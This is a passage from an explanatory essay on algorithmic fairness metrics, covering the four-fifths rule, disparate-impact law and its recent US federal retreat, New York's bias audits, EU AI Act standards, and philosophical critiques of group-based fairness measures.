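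*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, like the committee, judges policies by their consequences, so the result also matters less to someone who rejects that approach. A person who thinks race should not affect admission even indirectly might accept a less diverse and less well-prepared class to uphold that principle, although they would still have to defend a lottery. Not every college can pursue racial diversity directly, because in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race. They may still seek other forms of diversity, such as economic or geographic.

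### Evidence from systems in use

The evidence for these failures comes from proofs, invented examples, simulations and tests on benchmark data. None of these studies measures how often the failures occur in systems that institutions use. Amsterdam's model for selecting welfare applications to investigate is a rare documented case from practice. The city adjusted the model for fairness, then abandoned it after a live pilot.

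Levelling down could be common without anyone noticing because, as Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, developers usually report only the gap between groups. If a hospital announced that it had cut the gap in cancer detection from 20 percentage points to zero, patients could not tell whether it was finding more cancers in one group or missing more in the other. They could tell if the hospital published each group's detection rate before and after the change. Cherry-picking would be harder to detect, because an auditor would need to compare individuals within the same group and would often not know how those who were rejected would have fared.

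## From statistical test to legal standard

US employers have a legal reason to optimise one metric, the ratio between two groups' selection rates. In 1978 four federal agencies published the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which a ratio below 80% counts as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The agencies wanted a quick way to decide which employers to investigate. Software developers later turned the guideline into a definition of unlawful discrimination, and some companies that sell hiring tools now cite it to show that they comply with the law.

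### How a disparate-impact claim works

The legal doctrine behind the rule is disparate impact, under which an employer can break the law without intending to discriminate. The Supreme Court established it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to how well people did the job. The Court ruled that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, although lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for narrowing the doctrine, sets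 out the three steps of a claim:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between protected groups.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

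The first step requires more than comparing two percentages. In 1989 the Supreme Court considered a case against an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly non-white and whose other workers were mostly white. It held that this contrast was not enough, and that the workers had to identify the practice that caused it. Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) gives the example of a claim that the hiring of firefighters in Brooklyn disadvantages women. A court could compare women's share of those firefighters with their share of Brooklyn's population, or of the whole city's, since applicants come from all over New York.

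Suppose an employer's hiring test selects people at the same rates as the hypothetical lender, 50% of group A and 32% of group B. The employer would probably have to defend the test. It could win if the test predicted good work and nobody could propose an equally effective one with a smaller disparity. With the same figures, it could lose if it had no evidence that the test measured anything the job required. Raghavan and Kim write in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that very few claims succeed at the third step.

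### An enforcement guide from 1978

Watkins and Chen trace the four-fifths rule to guidance that California's fair employment agency issued in 1972, but they found no official explanation of why the agency chose 80%. By one account, some drafters wanted 70% and others wanted 90%, so they settled on 80%. The drafters also knew that the agency's staff could not run a statistical test in every case, so the rule gave staff a simple calculation to do first.

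The federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the rule in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC enforces Title VII and at the time faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. The agencies explained that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition". Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as evidence if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if it comes from only a few people, or if a recruitment drive has changed who applies.

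The rule's arithmetic gives 32/50 = 0.64 for the lender, well below 0.8. The result has no legal force, because the rule concerns employment and the US fair-lending regulations do not use it.

The ratio can mislead even in hiring. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67 for both, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have appeared to disadvantage men. Even at the larger firm, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in ten. Courts therefore rely more on tests of statistical significance, which estimate how often chance would produce such a gap. With enough data, however, those tests also detect differences that are too small to matter.

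The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. One that hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although its gap is 17 percentage points instead of half a point. Comparing rejection rates makes the second employer look worse. It is 2.7 times as likely to reject a Black applicant as a white one, while the first rejects 98.5% of Black applicants and 98% of white applicants.

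For these reasons, courts have generally refused to treat the rule as decisive, and an employer can win a case despite failing it or lose one despite passing it.

### How software developers adopted the rule

In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues defined a dataset as having "disparate impact" if the selection rate for a minority was no more than 80% of the rate for the majority. They said they chose the threshold only for convenience of notation. Their definition covers the disparity but leaves out the employer's justification and any less discriminatory alternative.

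It also changes which groups are compared. The Guidelines compare every group with whichever group has the highest selection rate. An employer that hired 50% of minority applicants and 32% of majority applicants would fail under the Guidelines but pass under the 2015 definition.

Six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and Chen examined suggested a threshold of 80%. The documentation for one, pymetrics' Audit-AI, described this threshold as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another, Aequitas, counted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair and applied this range to other metrics, including false positive rates. A commercial product for monitoring mortgages also used the threshold.

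The toolkits had been downloaded at least 600,000 times by February 2022, which Watkins and Chen treat as a sign of how far the mistake could spread. But more than half of those downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the only one of the seven that did not suggest a threshold. The three others with download figures had about 284,000 between them. One data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn still used 80%, taking the figure from IBM's toolkit. Watkins and Chen have no data on how the toolkits affected the people whom employers and lenders assessed, and they acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether the 2015 paper caused the threshold to spread.

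### Testing afterwards and optimising beforehand

A court examines a hiring practice after an employer has used it on real applicants. Raghavan and Kim describe how developers now use the same statistics beforehand, as a target. After building a model, a firm compares selection rates across groups. If it finds a significant gap, it removes the data that contribute to it, rebuilds the model, and repeats the process until the model passes. The firm may be acting in good faith, but it has made the first step of a legal claim hard to prove, so it may never have to justify the model.

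Researchers have used programs to search for the most accurate model whose ratio of selection rates is at least 0.8. Psychologists who design traditional hiring tests also check selection rates in advance, but they weigh a gap against other evidence about the test before deciding whether to change it. A developer who leaves that decision to a program may never learn what the alternatives were.

The hypothetical lender could raise its ratio from 0.64 to 0.8 by approving 80 more people in group B or rejecting 100 more in group A. Given the profits and losses in the earlier example of levelling down, the extra approvals would cost it about 71 units and the extra rejections 60, so a program that maximised profit would again level down.

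Tests before and after use also draw on different information.

| | Before use | After use |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | Past applicants or a test sample, who may differ from future applicants | The actual applicants |
| Outcomes, such as how long employees stay | Known for the people in the data | Unknown for rejected applicants |
| What an auditor can compare | Selection rates, accuracy and calibration | Selection rates |
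| Effect of biased labels | Can distort accuracy and calibration | None, because selection rates do not depend on labels |

Raghavan and Kim think a major advantage of testing early is that the outcomes are known, and they want audits to report accuracy and calibration for each group as well as selection rates. The advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because a developer's data on how long employees stay covers only people an employer chose to hire.

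A firm that chooses the data for its own audit can influence the result, deliberately or not. The lender's model approves 80% of people who would repay and 20% of people who would not. If a third rather than a fifth of the group B applicants in the test data would repay, the ratio would be 0.8 without any change to the model. A model may also pass in New York and fail in Atlanta because different people apply. Raghavan and Kim therefore argue that passing an audit should not protect a firm from a later discrimination claim.

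### Bias audits in New York and an equal-error bill in Idaho

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, made a version of this test mandatory. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

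The audit includes combinations of race and sex, so it could expose fairness gerrymandering across those groups. However, the city set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.64 and keep using the tool. The required calculations also leave out age and disability, and do not test whether the tool identifies people who would do the job well. An employer that publishes an audit can still face a discrimination claim.

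Few employers have published an audit of their hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices telling candidates about the tools from 13. The others have not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or is exempt from it.

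A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's own checks had missed many possible violations. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

A 2019 Idaho bill would have put a different metric into law by requiring pretrial risk tools to have balanced error rates between protected groups and everyone else. Chouldechova's equation implies that such a tool would generally have had unequal predictive values wherever the groups' rearrest rates differed, so the bill would have settled the COMPAS dispute in ProPublica's favour. Legislators dropped the requirement and instead passed a version that opens the tools to public inspection.

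### Leaving the choice to European standards bodies

The European Union's AI Act does not specify a fairness metric. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible sources of bias and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) explains that the Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers, so companies have a strong reason to follow one.

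In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, to write these standards. Their draft on bias, prEN 18283, was in public enquiry in late 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German standards institute DIN, describes the draft's scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

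This wording seems to let companies decide much of what counts as bias. The hypothetical lender could specify equal error rates, and might then argue that the 18-point gap in its selection rates is not an unwanted bias. The word "including" leaves room for biases that companies have not specified, and discrimination law would still apply. But if companies choose the metric, it matters whether they must defend their choice. If they had to publish the specification and their reasons for it, the people the system affects could dispute them. Jacobs and Wallach want anyone who proposes a fairness metric to make such dispute possible.

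Davis and Schmidt report two main criticisms of leaving bias to standards bodies. The first is about legitimacy. Technical committees that settle moral questions legislators left open exercise a power nobody elected them to have, but if they seek agreement among everyone with an interest, they may never reach it. The second is practical, since a standard could be too vague to help companies or too rigid for the many ways they use AI. Earlier technical documents on bias from the same bodies avoided taking a position on what bias is.

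Legislators had reasons for this approach. Standards bodies can revise a technical document faster than a parliament can amend a law, and with a common standard, companies know what to do. The Commission has responded to some of the criticism, and in January 2025 it told the standards bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights. Groups outside the industry can also take part. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that, during a five-week consultation on an earlier draft, the European Trade Union Confederation proposed more guidance on reducing bias. Davis and Schmidt concede that criticising the arrangement is easier than suggesting a better one.

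### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government now rejects much of the doctrine that gave rise to the four-fifths rule. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the 1978 Guidelines were unconstitutional.

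Other agencies followed. OPM, the federal personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC had listed repeal of the Guidelines among its plans. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines.

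On 7 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims. It will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. The agency also now interprets the federal law on equal credit as covering only intentional discrimination, as Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* explains. Under that interpretation, the hypothetical lender's ratio of 0.64 would not violate the law even if the lender could not justify it.

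These changes affect federal enforcement more than the law itself. Disparate impact remains in Title VII, and American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither an agency nor the president can repeal a statute. People can still bring private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

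The government is also giving up data that helped it find disparities. From 1966, the EEOC required companies with at least 100 employees to report the race and sex of their workforce each year. In July 2026 the agency proposed ending this requirement, and in December it voted 2–1 to do so (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The reports covered employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate selection rates from them, but the EEOC used them to set priorities and inform some investigations.

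### Which comparison reveals harm

In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admission to four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The case depends on the choice of comparison. The parents who sued allege intentional discrimination rather than disparate impact, but the courts still have to decide whether the admissions policy harmed anyone.

ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) describes how the county began to consider poverty at applicants' schools. The share of Asian American pupils, who were concentrated in more affluent schools, then fell. The county now holds a lottery, and pupils from affluent schools need a higher test score to enter it. The parents say the county designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans, while the county calls it "a colorblind lottery".

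Suppose that 300 of 1,000 applicants are Asian American and that there are 100 places. Asian American applicants received 50 places under the old policy and receive 35 under the new one. They are still doing well compared with the applicant pool, with 35% of the places and 30% of the applications, but they have lost 15 places compared with the old policy.

The lower courts compared admissions with the applicant pool, found no harm and dismissed the case. The parents object that under this test a government could set racial targets, meet them and avoid any inquiry into its motives. Their preferred comparison is also questionable, because it treats the old policy's results as the norm. The Supreme Court will consider whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted their group must show that it disproportionately harmed the group. If they must, a government that passes one numerical test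 may never have to explain why it adopted the policy.

### The case for and against numerical tests

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that disparate-impact law pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The Office of Legal Counsel adds that nearly every job qualification affects some groups more than others, so most employers face the same pressure.

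Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, replies that the law protects every group and forbids only unjustified disparities. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) describes a trucking company that rejected women as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done the work successfully. Under disparate-impact law, the EEOC could challenge the test without proving that the company wanted to exclude women. Being able to bring a case without proving intent matters more when software rejects people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain.

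Another argument for comparing selection rates is that biased labels do not distort them. Raghavan and Kim add that pressure to reduce a gap in these rates can lead firms to look for models that are just as accurate but less unequal.

Burrows corrects the claim that the law requires employers to favour some groups, but does not show how employers behave when a lawsuit would be expensive. Raghavan and Kim want to keep numerical tests, but their account of firms that rebuild a model until it passes supports the Office of Legal Counsel on this point. An employer may find it cheaper to remove a disparity than to justify it, whether or not the disparity is fair.

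The Office of Legal Counsel would ease this pressure by making disparities easier to justify. An employer would need to show only that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. That would weaken the step that protected the workers in *Griggs*, because Duke Power could plausibly have argued that a high school education was helpful. Raghavan and Kim's proposal to measure a model's accuracy before a firm uses it might ease the pressure while keeping the stricter standard. An employer with good evidence that its test predicts performance has less reason to fear a low ratio, though it would have to pay for that evidence and could still be sued.

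## What comparisons between groups leave out of justice

An employer whose hiring test selects every group at the same rate will rarely face a disparate-impact claim, even if the test is useless. Other group metrics can miss equally serious problems. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on scores that defendants may struggle to understand or challenge. Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, thinks the field has concentrated on how people fare compared with one another and neglected what the state owes each person.

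Suppose two groups have the same base rate, and a system gives both the same spread of scores and makes the same share of mistakes in each. The system then satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration within groups. If its decisions are still unjust, comparing the groups will not show why.

### Reasons, hearings and appeals

A welfare office uses a system like this to detect fraud. In each group of 1,000 claimants, 100 have cheated. Using the software, the office accuses 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 honest claimants. It tells nobody what evidence it has and offers no appeal. Narayanan reports that people accused of welfare fraud through automated systems have often lacked such protections, even though the data behind the accusations are often flawed. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal involving one of these systems.

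A defender of metrics could reply that good procedures improve the numbers. If half of the honest people accused won an appeal, the false positive rate would fall from 10% to 5%. The office could also publish how often it gives reasons, how long appeals take and how many succeed in each group. All of this can be measured, and the obstacle is mostly cost. Narayanan finds that institutions resist appeals more than correcting disparities, because appeals need staff and many institutions automated to save on staff.

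But the 80 people in each group who did cheat also have a claim to see the evidence and answer it, even if a hearing would not change the result. That claim does not depend on any error rate. Counting hearings also raises the usual problem of construct validity, because the count includes hearings held by an official who never changes a decision. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) tries to measure a related wrong, in which institutions are unfair to people as sources of knowledge, for example by not believing them.

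### Desert, need and whether to ration at all

*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022) describes four principles for allocating something scarce: treat people equally, reward those who deserve it, help those who need it, or do the most good overall. The same predictions can serve opposite principles. For example, a university department that predicts how influential its researchers will become could reward the top 10% or offer extra support to the bottom 10%. If two groups have the same spread of predictions, either policy would select the same proportion of each group, so comparing the groups does not help the department choose a policy.

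Equality and efficiency can also conflict. In an example from Kuppler and colleagues, an institution has two places for three people, who would gain two, three and four units from a place. Choosing the people who would gain three and four does the most good, but choosing those who would gain two and four makes the final outcomes most equal, with inequality of 0.05 instead of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

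Measurement can still inform such choices. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing risk tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Their criticism applies to detention for every group, and they put a value on liberty, which many researchers had avoided doing. Narayanan also cites work showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by paying for extra places than by improving its predictions of who needs them most.

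The survey would not settle the matter for someone who thinks the state fails to respect people as responsible agents when it jails them for what they might do. That person would object even if respondents had minded jail much less. The objection is not about the amount of harm, so better data cannot answer it.

### Equal treatment without respect

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson, 1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people can receive everything they are due under a theory of distribution and still suffer an injustice. She criticises luck egalitarianism, which Arneson (1999), in a reply, describes as aiming to eliminate the effects of unchosen bad luck as far as possible. Anderson imagines a "State Equality Board" that posts compensation cheques with explanatory letters. In one letter, the board tells people without marketable talents that others do not value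 what little they have to offer.

The insult would remain even if the board kept its reasons secret, because it would still be paying people for being inferior. Anderson argues that the payments would not express compassion, because compassion responds to suffering, whereas luck egalitarians would compensate people who are not suffering and merely have less than others. Anderson thinks equality should aim to end oppression and create a community whose members relate to one another as equals.

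Automated hiring is a modern example. Narayanan describes tools that score candidates on recorded video interviews, or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Journalists who tested one video tool found that digitally adding a bookshelf or glasses to a recording greatly raised its score. If such a tool produced random numbers, it would satisfy every group metric whenever base rates were equal. Narayanan thinks it would still demean candidates by making their chances depend on working out how to please a machine. Employers mostly use these tools to fill retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them.

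Some of this could be measured but has not been. Researchers could count the jobs for which employers use the tools and, if vendors allowed it, test whether the scores predict performance. They could also ask candidates whether they felt demeaned. But if Anderson is right, the answers would not settle whether an institution disrespected the candidates, because disrespect can lie in its reasons, which they may never learn.

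### Injustice that no single decision causes

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young called it structural injustice when many people follow accepted rules and together leave others vulnerable to deprivation or domination. For example, a tenant may become homeless even though no landlord, employer or official has wronged them. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has applied Young's idea to algorithms and argues that research on algorithmic fairness, as currently conceived, does not accommodate it.

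*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a paper on software in education, gives the example of software that may treat mainstream US English as normal and African American Language as ungrammatical. Suppose that Black pupils learn to write mainstream English for an automated essay test and do as well as white pupils. The groups' scores and error rates are equal, but many of the Black pupils have had to set aside the language they speak at home.

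A school could reply that its pupils benefit from learning the English that employers reward, and that it cannot change employers' attitudes alone. This may justify the school's decision, but not ranking one variety of English above the other, which is what a critic of the structure objects to.

Tang, London, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that researchers can measure such structures using social determinants. These are features of people's circumstances, such as the funding of local schools, that shape their lives without belonging to any individual. Measuring them could reveal causes that a comparison by race alone conceals.

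A comparison between groups leaves open who has to act. In 2016, white residents of US cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. The disparity was easy to measure, but people disagree about how far a company must make up for a history of segregation it did not create. Narayanan thinks the public should settle this through debate and democratic politics, rather than scholars settling it by choosing a metric.

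### Who chooses the objective

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that most fairness criteria take the decision-maker's goal for granted. They use "merit", *M*, for whatever the decision-maker wants from people, such as repayment or productivity. Let *W* be 1 for each person it selects and 0 for everyone else, and let *c* be the cost of selecting someone. It maximises the average of

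*W* × (*M* − *c*).

Suppose *M* is either 0 or 1, *c* lies between them, and the decision-maker can predict *M* perfectly. The decision-maker then selects everyone with *M* = 1 and nobody else. This satisfies predictive parity and equalised odds, as the perfect predictor of arrests did in the policing example. Unlike demographic parity, these two criteria therefore allow any inequality that follows from the decision-maker's goal, whatever caused the differences in merit.

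Kasy and Abebe, like Green, object to judging one decision in isolation. In their example, people belong to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group and are either productive or unproductive, and all four combinations are equally common. Members of the advantaged group start with an income of 1 and members of the disadvantaged group with 0, and a job adds 1. An employer at first receives a subsidy for hiring disadvantaged people, so it hires all of them, along with the productive members of the advantaged group. Then the government withdraws the subsidy.

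| | Income with subsidy | Income without subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |
| Productive share of those hired, advantaged group | 100% | 100% |
| Productive share of those hired, disadvantaged group | 50% | 100% |

Withdrawing the subsidy achieves predictive parity, but some members of the disadvantaged group lose their whole income.

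Kasy and Abebe found a similar pattern in the COMPAS data. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. One lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by a point, and the other predicted rearrest perfectly.

| | Adjusted by race | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants flagged who were rearrested | 67% | 64% | 100% |
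| White defendants flagged who were rearrested | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black defendants | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Average days in jail, white defendants | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |

The actual scores come closer to predictive parity than the adjusted ones, but they produce a racial gap in jail time almost twice as large, at 23.5 days instead of 12.2. Perfect prediction leaves that gap nearly unchanged, at 23.0 days, although Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between and within the races increases at each step. Perfect prediction does greatly increase inequality among defendants as a whole, widening the range that covers the middle half of jail times from 25 to 60 days. The estimates assume that scores are effectively random among defendants with the same recorded details, which Kasy and Abebe acknowledge is a strong assumption.

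The usual fairness metrics omit inequality in people's lives, but it can be measured. An institution can also make reducing inequality its own goal, and *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) examines this case.

Kasy and Abebe propose measuring power too, by calculating how much an institution would have to value each person's gains for its decisions to be best. Suppose a loan costs $1,000 to provide and would raise Ana's income by $2,000 and Ben's by $5,000. A lender approves Ana and rejects Ben. These decisions make sense as a way to promote welfare only if the lender values each extra dollar for Ana at more than 50 cents and each extra dollar for Ben at less than 20 cents. The lender's policy therefore gives Ana's gains at least two and a half times the weight of Ben's.

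These weights describe whose gains count, but not who decided that. A lender that chose this policy for profit would have the same weights as one that adopted it on the orders of an elected legislature. We can learn who chose a policy from ownership and law, but whether they had the right to choose it is a question about legitimate authority. Naudts (2024) draws on Young's account of democracy to propose institutional practices that would let people voice their needs and be heard.

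### Fair predictions and just decisions

Kuppler and colleagues believe that researchers have confused fairness with justice. They propose treating fairness as a property of predictions and justice as a property of the rule that turns predictions into decisions. A bank that lends to the people most likely to repay may be following a just rule, but its predictions are unfair if its model underestimates women's chances of repaying. If the bank wants to correct for past discrimination, it should change its lending rule and keep its predictions as accurate as possible.

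Their standard for predictions, error fairness, requires that errors be unrelated to any characteristic, including ones the law does not protect. They argue that a system biased against left-handed people would wrong those people too, particularly if a public agency used it and they had no alternative. They suggest testing for error fairness by checking how well people's recorded details explain the variation in a model's errors.

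The earlier example of groups C and D shows a gap in this proposal. The lender's information about group D was less revealing, but a model that correctly reports everyone's chance of repaying has errors that average zero at every score in both groups, so it passes a standard version of the proposal's fairness test. Yet among people who would repay, the lender rejects three times as many in group D as in group C. If a creditworthy applicant in group D complains about this, the complaint is about prediction errors, which Kuppler and colleagues say principles of justice should not regulate.

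Their strict definition would detect it, because the errors in group D are typically larger. But for yes-or-no outcomes, a model can meet that definition only by predicting perfectly or by giving everyone the same score. Kuppler and colleagues accept that the definition may be impossible to meet in full and present it as an aspiration.

Most of the other difficulties shift to the choice of decision rule. Kuppler and colleagues compare choosing a rule to operationalising a construct. For example, a hospital might use life expectancy to represent need when it allocates kidneys. People can dispute that choice just as they dispute fairness metrics. The rule an institution adopts also depends partly on the bargaining power of the people involved, and Kuppler and colleagues give no general argument for which rule it should adopt.

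Narayanan draws a further reason for doubt from a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract and that they discover what they value by choosing between specific policies. If so, an institution may be unable to choose a principle of justice first and then derive its rule from it.

The separation is still useful because it makes clear what an institution has to defend. A hospital that ranks patients by predicted cost would have to explain to its critics why cost is a good way to decide who gets care, even if its predictions were accurate.

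### What people call unfair

Experiments suggest that people care about several things that group metrics omit. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such studies, distinguishes the fairness of outcomes, procedures and the information people receive. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which people considered assessments by an algorithm less fair than identical assessments by humans. Group metrics could not explain that difference, because the assessments were the same. The paper also cites a study in which giving reasons for public decisions made them seem fairer.

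The 2026 cancer-detection study by Tong and colleagues and the 2025 study of risk labels by Nguyen and colleagues also found that people departed from formal criteria. But the participants judged hypothetical or unfamiliar cases and had nothing at stake.

Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, suggest that such differences arise because people judge a system against their own idea of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. They also expect formal metrics to miss respectful treatment, adequate explanations and the right to contest a decision. They have not yet tested their framework, but plan to interview people such as applicants and caseworkers.

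Lindermayr and colleagues would call a system fair only if it passes a formal audit and the people it affects judge it fair. The second condition gives perceptions too much authority. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and the outcome affected their ratings more than being told that the algorithm was very biased against particular groups. People who benefit from an injustice may therefore see nothing wrong with it. Its victims may not object either, and Anderson points out that managing to be happy under oppression does not justify it.

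Surveys can still reveal complaints an auditor would not have thought to look for, such as not being given reasons for a decision. But if institutions treated the ratings as proof of justice, the welfare office could improve its score by sending polite, plausible explanations to people it had wrongly accused.

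## Does measuring fairness change what counts as just?

Suppose a welfare office sends polite explanations to people it has wrongly accused, to raise its fairness rating. It is pursuing the rating at the expense of fairness. This is goal displacement, and the staff may know that the letters are a sham. Redefinition goes further, because it requires the staff to believe that an accusation is fair whenever people rate it as fair. They would then see nothing wrong with the letters.

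Jacobs and Wallach described how goal displacement might lead to redefinition. The full argument has four premises:

1. Justice includes considerations that the fairness metrics in use leave out.
2. Institutions need something they can audit, so they adopt a metric.
3. They then direct the design of their systems, their legal compliance and their public defence at the metric.
4. In time, people come to mean the metric when they speak of fairness.

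The conclusion is that the measure has redefined the goal. The first three premises could be true of an employer whose recruiters privately think its audited hiring tool is unfair, so the fourth needs separate evidence. The difference matters because recruiters who still have a wider idea of fairness can notice when the metric goes wrong.

### Why institutions adopt a metric

The premise that metrics leave out parts of justice is well supported. Comparing outcomes between groups does not show whether people were given reasons or a hearing, whether they got what they deserved, or who should decide. Green writes that no mathematical definition fully captures the philosophical idea of fairness, although each captures a desirable principle. Researchers who work on metrics say much the same. *Fair Enough* (2021), which tries to cut a list of dozens of metrics to about ten, accepts that an algorithm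 could satisfy every metric on the list and still perpetuate social inequities.

The historian Theodore Porter argued that officials with powerful critics adopt calculations because these make a decision look less like a personal choice. Officials whom everyone trusts can rely on their own judgment. One of Porter's examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed strict cost-benefit analysis while rival agencies and businesses were attacking its projects. An employer accused of discrimination is in a similar position, because a ratio from an outside auditor is easier to defend than a claim that its recruiters are fair-minded.

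To produce such a ratio, an institution has to measure different things on a common scale, which sociologists call commensuration. A selection rate counts a rejection by a manager after a careful interview the same as a rejection by a faulty video tool. This lets people compare employers, but it leaves out the reasons for each decision. Someone who says that lower error rates can never make up for denying people a hearing is refusing to put the two on one scale.

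The choice of metric also depends on what is easy to count. According to *Privacy at a Price* (2024), group fairness is often easier to define and measure than individual fairness, and researchers have tended to concentrate on it. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied how international organisations measure human rights and violence against women, and distinguished two effects of their indicators. Governments act to improve their scores, which resembles goal displacement, and people start to understand the problem in the indicator's terms, which resembles redefinition.

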